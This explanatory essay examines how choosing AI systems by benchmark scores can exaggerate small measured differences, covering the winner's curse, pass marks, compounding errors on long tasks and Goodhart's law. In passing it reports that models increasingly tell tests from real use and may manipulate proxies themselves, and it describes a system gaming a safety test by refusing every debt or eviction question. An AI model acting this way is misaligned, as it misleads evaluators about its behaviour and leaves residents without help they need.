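# Whether choosing AI systems by benchmark scores amplifies small measured differences

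## What it means to choose an AI system by a test score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a method for marking the responses. Developers run benchmarks on their models and publish the results, and websites called leaderboards rank the models by score. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use such evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and firms use them to judge whether it can take over a particular job.

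The leading systems' scores are often very close. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, counted 13 rises in the top score during 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. The median rise was 0.8 percentage points, or four tasks. So a purchase, an approval or a release can depend on a handful of tasks. Whether this gives small differences too much weight depends partly on what "amplify" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

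### How a score comes about

An evaluation in *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, has three parts: a dataset of test items, something that produces an answer to each item, and a scorer that grades the answer. An item can be a multiple-choice question, which a program can grade by comparing letters. It can also be a short factual question with a free-text answer, which a second language model usually compares with a reference answer. Other items are practical tasks, such as "capture the flag" exercises in which the model gets a shell on an isolated computer and has to find a hidden string of text.

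That last kind of item needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output, and stops the attempt at some limit. The AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A two-point lead may therefore come from the scaffold, which matters to a buyer who plans to use a different one.

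The scorer turns a response into a mark. It consists of a judge, a rubric (a written marking scheme) and a cut-off. Code is the cheapest judge, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Model judges handle open-ended answers better but need to be calibrated against people. Anthropic treats human experts as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive.

Each item usually earns 1 or 0, and the headline score is the average. Because a model's output varies from run to run, careful evaluators run the model several times on each item and must then choose how to combine the results. If a system succeeds on a task three times in four, its expected score over three attempts is 75% if evaluators average the attempts, about 42% if they require all three to succeed, and about 98% if they require at least one to succeed.

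### Why choosers settle for a proxy

Suppose a city council wants to buy an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit. The quality it cares about, the target, is correct and dependable answers over the life of the contract. To observe the target directly, the council would have to try each candidate with real residents, pay specialists to check the answers, and wait for serious mistakes to appear. But it wants to sign next month, so it uses an evaluation proxy, a quick and cheap test whose score stands in for the target.

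Choosing an AI system by its test score is common and often sensible. NIST, the US standards institute, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though they cannot serve every purpose. Governments have an extra reason not to wait for better evidence. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while acting late may leave people exposed. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes any test a weaker guide to how a model behaves in real use.

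*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, warns that the decision to automate grading leads evaluators to favour tasks a machine can mark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review stops at 2024 and practice may have changed since, but a buyer who uses a published benchmark will probably get a test that doesn't closely match the job and reports no margin of error.

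### One contract, 81% against 79%

The council has one contract to award and puts 500 questions to two systems, A and B. A answers 405 correctly (81%) and B answers 395 (79%), a measured gap of ten questions, or two percentage points.

The council's choice depends on its selection rule, which is how it turns scores into a decision. If it takes the top score, it chooses A. If it sets a pass mark of 75%, both systems pass and it must choose on other grounds, such as price. If it sets the pass mark at 80%, only A passes, so the result is the same as taking the top score.

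The council could also sort the scores into bands and treat any system within three points of the leader as tied. Employers have argued for decades about whether to do this with hiring tests. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg contrast banding with strict top-down selection. Banding is based on the idea that no pre-employment test is perfectly reliable, so a difference between two applicants' scores may be measurement error. But a band also has a cutoff, so a system C with 389 correct answers (77.8%) would fall outside the council's band, although it is only six questions behind B.

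### Four meanings of "amplify"

The measured gap between two systems can differ from the true gap, which is the difference that unlimited testing of the same kind would show. If A and B are equally good and would each settle at 80% in the long run, A is ahead only because of the council's choice of questions and some run-to-run variation. With different luck, B would have been ahead with a flattering score. This effect is called the winner's curse. The top-scoring candidate's score tends to overstate its true score, because choosing the top score also favours lucky errors. As Xu and colleagues explain, each model's average is unbiased on its own, and sorting the averages introduces the bias. The size of the bias depends on the number of candidates, how close they are and the length of the test.

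Testing for the winner's curse requires measuring the chosen system again. Xu and colleagues split a benchmark's tasks in half, rank the models on one half, and rescore them on the other. If the leader's score drops on average, the ranking had inflated it. An inflated score does not necessarily mean a bad choice. If A and B are equally good, the council loses nothing by picking A, but it will expect A to perform better than it does.

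Scale stretching is the widening of a gap by the choice of test items or scoring scale, and it doesn't depend on luck. If A and B both answered the same 300 easy questions correctly, removing those questions leaves A with 105 out of 200 (52.5%) and B with 95 (47.5%), which widens the gap from two points to five. On the full 500 questions, A makes 95 mistakes and B makes 105, so A's supplier can advertise nearly 10% fewer errors. Neither method changes the systems or the strength of the evidence. The comparison depends on the questions that only one system answered correctly, and all of those are still in the test.

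It makes sense to drop easy questions, since a question that every candidate passes doesn't help anyone choose. An investigator can detect stretching by rescoring existing responses on other subsets of questions or other scales. But rescoring won't show which version of the gap is the right size. To determine that, the council needs to know how many extra wrong answers to residents a point corresponds to.

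A's supplier gets the whole contract and B's supplier gets nothing. This is the all-or-nothing effect, in which a small gap decides a whole contract, approval or market position. It comes from the selection rule and from having only one contract to award, so it would remain even if the council could measure both systems perfectly. If the council picks the worse system, it loses only the difference between the two in the target, which may be tiny, while the losing supplier loses the whole contract. Test data alone can't show how often small gaps decide such outcomes. That requires records of tender scores, approvals, release decisions and market shares, preferably with cases just above and just below a cut-off.

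In compounding, a small true gap per step or per request grows into a large difference over long tasks. Unlike the winner's curse, it starts from a real gap. If a system completes each step with probability $p$, and one error ruins the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 81% and 79% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 12% of the time with A and 9.5% with B. The gap in percentage points has barely changed, but A now succeeds over a quarter more often than B. The effect is much stronger when accuracy per step is close to 100%. A system with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, while one with 98% has an even chance of completing about 34.

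Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by assuming that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. They offer it as an illustration, and in their own experiments accuracy per step fell as tasks grew longer. Direct evidence on compounding therefore has to come from running systems on long tasks. Putting the council's scores straight into the formula would also be a mistake, because a benefit question is not a step in a longer task. The gap does not compound if residents ask one question and leave.

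### When the gap shrinks instead

A measured gap can also predict a smaller gap in the target, partly because of luck. If some of A's two-point lead is chance, the best guess at the true gap will usually be below two points. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across a wider set of similar questions. The latter is close to what "true" means here. Using GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the report found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one.

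Even a gap that is entirely real can shrink in use. Perhaps council staff will check every answer before it goes out and catch most mistakes from either system, or residents will mostly ask easy questions that both systems get right. A two-point gap on the test might then become a half-point gap in the answers residents receive, or no gap at all. More test questions of the same kind would not reveal this. Someone would have to compare test scores with performance in use for the same systems, and the council relied on a test to avoid the expense of observing that performance.

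### Error, validity and two kinds of reliability

Random error is the part of a score that would average out with more questions, more runs or more judges. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American standards for educational and psychological testing, counts score differences between alternate forms of a test, or between qualified raters, as random error.

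Systematic error shifts a score in the same direction every time, so adding questions won't remove it. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. If B always saves its files elsewhere, it loses that mark in every run. Scorers can also introduce systematic error. One of the ready-made model graders in *Inspect* uses the model under test as the judge unless the evaluator names another, so a careless evaluator could end up with A and B each grading its own answers.

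Even if there were no error of either kind and A really were two points better on questions of this sort, the council could still be wrong to prefer it. The test may reward recall of the regulations when residents mostly need help working out what to ask. This is a problem of validity, which is whether a score supports the claim or decision it is used for. Bean and colleagues concentrate on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test is supposed to measure. External validity is whether results carry over to real conditions. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Validity also depends on how a test is used, so the council's 500 questions might be good enough to weed out hopeless candidates but not to separate A from B.

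Measurement reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between systems. It depends on which systems are compared. The same 500 questions will have high measurement reliability across systems that score from 20% to 90%, and much lower reliability across systems that all score around 80%. High reliability across a broad group is therefore little evidence that the test can distinguish top systems whose scores are close.

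System reliability is how consistently and predictably an AI system does its job. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm that failures do. They treat all four separately from average accuracy. They measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on each task. Two agents that both average 80% on 500 questions can get different consistency scores. An agent that always fails the same 100 questions and always passes the rest gets 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of passing each question gets 0.36.

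An evaluator with enough runs can measure an erratic system very precisely, so a system can be unreliable even when the measurement of it is reliable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that targeted mitigation is possible when failures form a fixed, identifiable set, but not when they change from run to run. If B's mistakes all concern two obscure regulations, the council can send those questions to staff. B may then be the better purchase, despite its 79%, if A's mistakes are scattered at random.

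## Theory: what choosing the top score does to measurement error

A system's measured score $X$ is its true score $T$ plus a random error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

Measurement error averages zero for a single system but above zero for the top scorer among several, an effect called the winner's curse. Its size can be calculated from a few assumptions about the candidates and the test.

### Ten equally good systems

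Suppose ten suppliers bid and all ten systems have a true score of 80%. If a system gets each question right with probability $p$, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) on $N$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. With 500 questions the errors are close to a normal distribution, and the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the council should expect a top score of about 80 + 1.54 × 1.79 = 82.75%, from a system that is no better than the other nine. It should also expect the leader to be nearly a point, or five questions, ahead of the runner-up.

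| Equally good systems (true score 80%) | Expected top score, 500 questions | Expected top score, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| 30 | 83.7% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 82.2% |

Adding candidates raises the overstatement slowly. Adding questions also reduces it slowly, since halving it takes four times as many questions. Xu and colleagues prove that this square-root rate applies to groups of tied models on a leaderboard, however strongly the models' results on a task are correlated. The council would need about 15,000 questions to reduce the expected overstatement among ten equal systems to half a point.

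These figures assume that the systems' errors are independent, as they would be if each system got its own questions. But the council puts the same 500 questions to everyone. If the set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and that doesn't help any one system to win. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two systems' errors and $\sigma$ the standard error. Each error then has a shared part and a part of its own, and only the second, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, affects who comes top. The expected overstatement for ten systems becomes

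$$1.54 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models is about the same as the variance of one model alone. For two equally noisy scores, the variance of the difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of one, so the rule implies that the correlation $\rho$ is about 0.5. With that correlation, the expected top score among the ten systems falls from 82.75% to about 81.95%. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the correlation will differ from pair to pair. Two versions of the same model probably agree on more questions than two unrelated models, so chance contributes less to the difference between their scores.

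Because of this correlation, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question. The council's systems A and B answered 405 and 395 questions correctly. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they disagree on about 80 questions, with A alone right on 45 and B alone right on 35. If the systems were equally good, each of those 80 would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would come up about three times in ten. If they instead disagreed on only 12 questions and A alone was right on 11, the gap would still be two points, but equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The headline scores are the same in both cases, so the council should ask for the results on each question.

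### When the systems really differ

Real candidates are rarely equal, and the overstatement shrinks as the differences between them grow. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the general case, in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They called this general form of the winner's curse the optimizer's curse. They used "expected disappointment" for the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate.

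Smith and Winkler's example has three options and measures values in standard errors of the estimates. The figures below come from their 2007 correction, because a mistake in the original simulation made the disappointment shrink too quickly as the options moved apart. At a spacing of one standard error, they first reported a disappointment of 0.22, and the corrected figure is 0.54.

| Spacing of the true values (in standard errors) | Expected disappointment (in standard errors) | Chance of choosing the best option |
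|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

One standard error on the council's test is 1.8 points. If the council had three candidates whose true scores were spaced 1.8 points apart, it would choose the best one nearly three times in four, but it would still overrate its choice by about a point on average.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, worked out how to estimate an option's true value after it has been chosen for having the top score. One of their examples is a 1980s US trial of job training for people who had left high school early. Only one of the 13 sites, in San Jose, showed a large gain in earnings, more than $6,500 per person over two years. The Department of Labor later tried to reproduce the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of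 $1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000.

This probably wasn't a winner's curse, though it looks like one. When Andrews and colleagues corrected the San Jose estimate, it moved by at most $3, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that luck was unlikely to have decided the order. They conclude that the programme's true effect was different at the new sites. They also point out that a large sample does not by itself prevent the winner's curse, since at any sample size there can be candidates close enough for luck to decide which comes first.

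Their correction uses the runner-up's score. Because A won, its score had to be above B's 79%. The correction finds the true score for which 81% would be the median of A's possible winning scores. If I treat the errors as independent, that true score is about 80.6%.

The method works badly when the scores are very close. If B had been only one question behind, at 80.8%, the method would put A's true score at about 70%, which is absurdly low for a system that got 405 of 500 questions right. This happens because a very narrow win is typical of a weak system that needed a lot of luck to win. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, which keeps the estimate within a wide conventional interval. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticises some other corrections because their intervals are as wide when the winner is obvious as when the scores are close.

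### How much of a two-point gap to believe

To estimate the true gap between A and B, the council needs some idea of how much the finalists differ. Suppose that true scores on the shortlist are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The error variance is 1.79² = 3.2, so measurement reliability is

$$r = \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 3.2} \approx 0.24$$

The best guess at a system's true score starts from the shortlist's average $\mu$ and moves only a fraction $r$ of the way towards the measured score:

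$$\hat{T} = \mu + r(X - \mu)$$

The gap between two systems shrinks by the same factor, so the measured gap of 2 points implies an expected true gap of about 0.5 points. That estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so A has roughly a 65% chance of being the better system.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Measurement reliability | Expected true gap | Chance that the leader is better |
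|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.07 | 0.14 points | 58% |
| 1 point | 0.24 | 0.48 points | 65% |
| 2 points | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 72% |
| 10 points | 0.97 | 1.9 points | 78% |

Testing the systems on the same questions helps here too. If their errors correlate at 0.5 and the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected true gap rises to about 0.8 points, and the chance that the leader is truly better rises to about 76%.

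This is the simplest way random error amplifies differences. With a 1-point spread and independent errors, two finalists picked at random differ by about 1.1 points in true score but 2.3 in measured score. Anyone who takes measured gaps at face value will, on average, overestimate the difference between finalists by a factor of about two.

The council can estimate the spread by taking the variance of the scores and subtracting the part that sampling error accounts for, though an estimate from ten or so candidates is rough. Andrews and colleagues used this method for the job-training sites and found that the true effects varied only about half as much as the estimates. They also show that shrinkage removes the winner's curse only on average, and only if the assumed distribution is right. When they assumed a normal distribution for data on US neighbourhoods, where it fitted poorly, the resulting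 intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city. The 65% above is therefore only a reasonable working figure.

### An inflated score can still belong to the best choice

Shrinkage moves every score towards the average by the same factor, so it leaves the order unchanged. If the errors are independent, equally large and well behaved, the system with the highest score also has the highest expected true score. A statistics blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), distinguishes the curse, which is an over-optimistic estimate, from a bad decision.

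Suppose ten finalists have true scores that average 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected top score is about 83.2%, but the system that gets it has an expected true score of about 80.8%, which is 2.4 points lower. The council still does better than if it chose at random, which would give it 80% on average. With perfect information it could expect 81.5%, so measurement error lowers the expected true score of its choice by about 0.8 points. If the finalists' true scores were closer together, the council would choose the wrong system more often, but each wrong choice would lose it fewer points.

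Using separate questions to choose a system and to estimate its score would remove the disappointment, but it would leave fewer questions for making the choice. If the council chooses on 250 questions and keeps the other 250 for an unbiased estimate, its expected gain over choosing at random falls from 0.75 to 0.57 points. In the job-training simulations, the true effect at the chosen site was about a quarter lower when the choice used only half the data.

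The shortfall does harm if the council has promised residents 83% accuracy or relied on that figure to cut the number of staff who check answers.

### From the test to the job

So far, "true score" has meant the true score on the test, which is only a proxy for the council's target. Suppose that among the finalists, true test scores and performance on the job correlate at 0.5. If the relationship is linear, a system whose true test score is one standard deviation higher performs, on average, half a standard deviation better on the job.

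The expected true gap between A and B was 0.48 points, or 0.48 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.5 halves the expected gap on the job to 0.24 standard deviations, and the chance that A is the better assistant falls from 65% to about 57%. Even unlimited testing would not prevent this halving.

The correlation also has to be the one among finalists, which may be much lower than the published one. Suppose that test scores across the whole market have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.8 with performance on the job. If the same linear relationship, with the same scatter around it, holds at every score level, the correlation among finalists whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point is only about 0.13. Each point still predicts the same difference in job performance, but the finalists differ by so few points that which of them does the job better depends mostly on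 other qualities.

### Systems near a pass mark

With a pass mark, the council no longer compares systems with each other, and measurement error takes a different form. Suppose that it requires safe responses to 95% of 200 test prompts, so that a system may fail on at most ten. The chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of zero to ten failures:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{200}{k} q^k (1-q)^{200-k}$$

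where $q$ is the system's true failure rate.

| True safe-response rate | Chance of passing, 200 prompts | Chance of passing, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 94% | 34% | 10% |
| 95% | 58% | 54% |
| 96% | 82% | 95% |
| 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the required rate is 95%, a system with a true rate of 94% passes a third of the time, and one at 96% fails nearly a fifth of the time. The share of passing systems that are really below the mark depends on the mix of applicants. If half are at 94% and half at 96%, about 29% of those that pass fall short. If four in five are at 94%, the share is 62%. A supplier that can test a 94% system three times on fresh prompts will pass at least once about 71% of the time. This is the winner's curse again, because the supplier picks the luckiest result.

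The usual error formulas are unreliable here. A normal approximation puts the 94% system's chance of passing at 28%, but the exact figure is 34%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows worse failures on a mathematics test with 15 questions, where the standard error bars sometimes have zero width or extend past 0 or 100%. A system with 200 safe responses out of 200 would also get an error bar of zero width, even though a system with a true rate of 98.5% has about a 5% chance of a perfect result.

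A longer test makes fewer mistakes, but it also strengthens the all-or-nothing effect. With less measurement error to blur the cut-off, a small true difference changes the chance of approval more. With 200 prompts, a system with a true score of 94% has a 34% chance of approval, and one with a true score of 96% has an 82% chance. With 1,000 prompts, the chances are 10% and 95%. Whether that is a fault depends on whether 95% marks a real change in the harm to residents or is just a round number. Adding a safety margin to the pass mark, called a guard band, lets fewer unsafe systems through but also rejects more safe ones.

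### When the top scorer is the wrong choice

The argument that the top scorer is the best bet holds only when the scores have errors of similar size. Suppose that system C scores 84% on a supplier's test of 100 questions and D scores 82% on 2,000 similar questions, and that true scores again average 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The reliability of C's score is about 0.06, so its expected true score is 80.2%. D's reliability is 0.56 and its expected true score is 81.1%, so D is the better choice despite scoring two points lower.

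As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average, according to a model by the organisation theorist James March described in *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023). For example, suppose that 100 systems with a true score of 81% each take a 2,000-question test, and 100 systems with a true score of 80% each take a 100-question test. The best score will be about 83% in the first group and close to 90% in the second, so the leader will almost certainly come from the worse group. This problem largely goes away if all candidates answer the same questions the same number of times, but it matters for buyers who collect scores from different suppliers' reports.

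Liu and Tsay also report an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US music charts. On average, acts with a top-20 hit did worse with their next single than acts that had reached places 22 to 30. Their explanation is that popularity brings more popularity, so a very big hit depends more on early luck than a moderate one does. A benchmark has no such feedback during a test, but measures such as downloads or market share may.

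#### Rare but very large errors

Very large sampling errors are extremely rare on a 500-question test, but large errors of other kinds may be more common. Suppose that 2% of systems have trained on the test questions and gain 12 points from it, while true scores and sampling errors are as before. A system that scores 84% almost certainly has not trained on the questions, and its expected true score is about 81%. A system that scores 88% has about an 86% chance of having trained on them, and its expected true score is only 79.4%. The expected true score therefore rises with the measured score up to a point and then falls.

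Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error and look at options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of larger errors falls off. If the tail is light enough, as with a normal distribution, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options rises without limit. But if the error is heavy-tailed, so that its probability falls more slowly than any exponential, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the selected options falls back to that of the whole population, because an extreme score is then nearly always the result of a very large error.

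Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is often false in practice. They also tested two reward models, which score answers during training. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, though both models were small.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask how selective one can be before the proxy stops tracking the goal. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. With normal errors, the proxy remains useful among the top fraction $\alpha$ of options as long as, roughly, $\alpha > e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$. At a correlation of 0.99, one can select the top option in about 50 billion. With thick-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is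 to select no more tightly than $\alpha = \varepsilon$, which at the same correlation means the top 14%. With tighter selection, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the remaining options. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that selecting hard is safe, unless one also knows something about the largest errors.

#### Goodhart's law

These results are a mathematical treatment of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Most of the calculations above involve the regressional form, in which selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable, but on its own it only makes the winner less good than it looks.

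In the extremal form, the relation between proxy and goal changes at high scores. Suppose the council's safety test counts every refusal as a safe response. Among ordinary systems, those with higher scores may be better at recognising dangerous requests. But a system can reach 100% by refusing every question that mentions debt or eviction, which would make it useless to the residents who most need help. The top scorer is then a bad choice even if the council measures its score without error.

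The causal form arises when someone changes the proxy directly instead of only selecting by it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality, but pushing for length then produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial form, someone with different aims exploits the proxy, such as a supplier that tunes its system to a published test. The 2022 paper left out manipulation by the models themselves because the models it studied were too weak for it. That exclusion is harder to justify now that models can more often distinguish tests from real use.

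A council that picks one of ten finished systems applies only weak selection, so the regressional form will affect it most, and the top scorer will usually remain a sensible choice. But developers may already have compared hundreds of versions on the same benchmark and trained towards it, so all four forms may have affected the scores before the council sees them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents, describes Goodhart's law as optimisation that "amplifies slight differences" between what people say they want and what they really want. This gap is different from the one between A and B. Selection can move both systems further from what the council needs while leaving their scores almost level, so comparing the scores would not reveal the change.

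## Theory: when a small real difference grows in use

A small gap in accuracy can matter a great deal when one mistake spoils a long task. Suppose the council also wants a system that handles benefit claims from start to finish. It reads the forms, looks up the benefit rates, checks the household's income and drafts the decision. Each claim takes 100 steps, and an error in any of them makes the decision wrong. One candidate gets each step right 99% of the time and the other 99.5%, and we assume for now that these figures are their true accuracies.

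### From half a point to 24 points

If the steps are independent, the compounding formula $p^t$ gives these chances of finishing without an error.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.5% per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 23 points |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 7.5 points |

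The stronger system completes 138-step tasks half the time, and the weaker one achieves the same success rate on tasks half as long, at 69 steps. As tasks get longer, the gap between their success rates peaks at about 25 percentage points and then narrows, because both systems nearly always fail on very long tasks.

A half-point gain in accuracy increases the length of task a system can complete much more when accuracy is already near 100%. Sinha and colleagues show that when accuracy $p$ is close to 100%, the task length, in steps, that a system completes half the time is about $0.69/(1-p)$. A rise from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step to that length, a rise from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps, and a rise from 99.4% to 99.9% adds nearly 580. They argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to slow while the length of task that models can complete is growing exponentially.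 This is the best argument for taking small gaps seriously, because a buyer who treats 99% and 99.5% as a tie could miss a twofold difference in the length of work the systems can do.

### Failures among millions of requests

Failures on separate requests, such as residents' questions, do not compound, but a large service still has many of them.

| Accuracy of the two systems | Failures per million requests | Failures avoided | Relative reduction |
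|---|---|---|---|
| 79% and 81% | 210,000 and 190,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| 99% and 99.5% | 10,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 99.99% and 99.995% | 100 and 50 | 50 | 50% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the failures, but raising it from 79% to 81% prevents four times as many. The relative reduction in failures determines how the difference compounds, but the council needs the absolute reduction to decide whether the better system is worth its price. If the council gets 40,000 questions a year and each wrong answer costs £50 to put right, the half-point gain is worth about £10,000 a year.

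Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measure risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and note that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. If 1% of the stronger system's failures are serious but only 0.2% of the weaker system's are, the stronger system causes 50 serious failures per million requests and the weaker one causes 20, even though the weaker one fails twice as often.

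### What happens on long tasks

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Five of the seven models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

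Part of the reason is that errors led to more errors. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the earlier conversation, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

The researchers also looked for the longest list of words that leading models of 2025 could add up in one go with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy per step were constant, those lengths would correspond to about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would then differ by about 0.04 percentage points per step, which no test of a few hundred questions could detect, even though GPT-5's list is five times as long. The lengths are rough because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 samples for each of these models.

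Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine mostly older models follow a hidden chain of links, where the only way to find the next link was to inspect the current one. Three models tied at 100% on chains of two and four links, then came apart:

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% |

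A short test would have missed these differences, and the constant-accuracy formula would not have predicted them. Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at eight links, from which the formula predicts about 76% at 16, but the model scored 13%. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. With so few runs, the change of leader between eight and 16 links may be due to chance.

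The leader also changes with task length in *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps. GPT-5.5 led on tasks of up to five steps, Claude Opus 4.7 led on those of six to ten, and Gemini 3 Pro led on the longest, where it succeeded only 33% of the time. If each system's accuracy per step were constant, the same system would lead at every length. The longer tasks may also have differed in kind, but a buyer who relied on results from the shortest tasks would still have picked the wrong model for the longest.

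### Steps that are not independent

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. A small reasoning model worked through chains of simple arithmetic, and the first 24 steps were identical whether the chain had 24 steps or 48. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model's success rate on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Accuracy measured on short tasks can therefore overstate accuracy on long ones. If the council's two candidates lose accuracy at different rates as the paperwork grows, their half-point gap on short tasks is a poor guide to the gap at 100 steps.

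Clustered failures have the opposite effect. Suppose the 99% system gets every step wrong on one claim in 100, perhaps because the tenancy is unusual, and every step right on the rest. It completes 99% of claims, however long they are. If the 99.5% system fails in the same way on one claim in 200, the gap stays at half a percentage point. In a milder case, the weaker system has 99.8% accuracy per step on half the claims and 98.2% on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes 49% of 100-step claims rather than 37%.

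Real failures cluster. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated attempts at tasks set by METR, which measures what AI agents can do. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. In Pai and Xian (2026), *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, a model had to compute a cryptographic hash through 196 dependent tool calls, and several failed runs skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were correct, whereas independent errors at 99% accuracy per call would give 14%. Another 71 runs, including some aborted development runs, produced no answer, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%.

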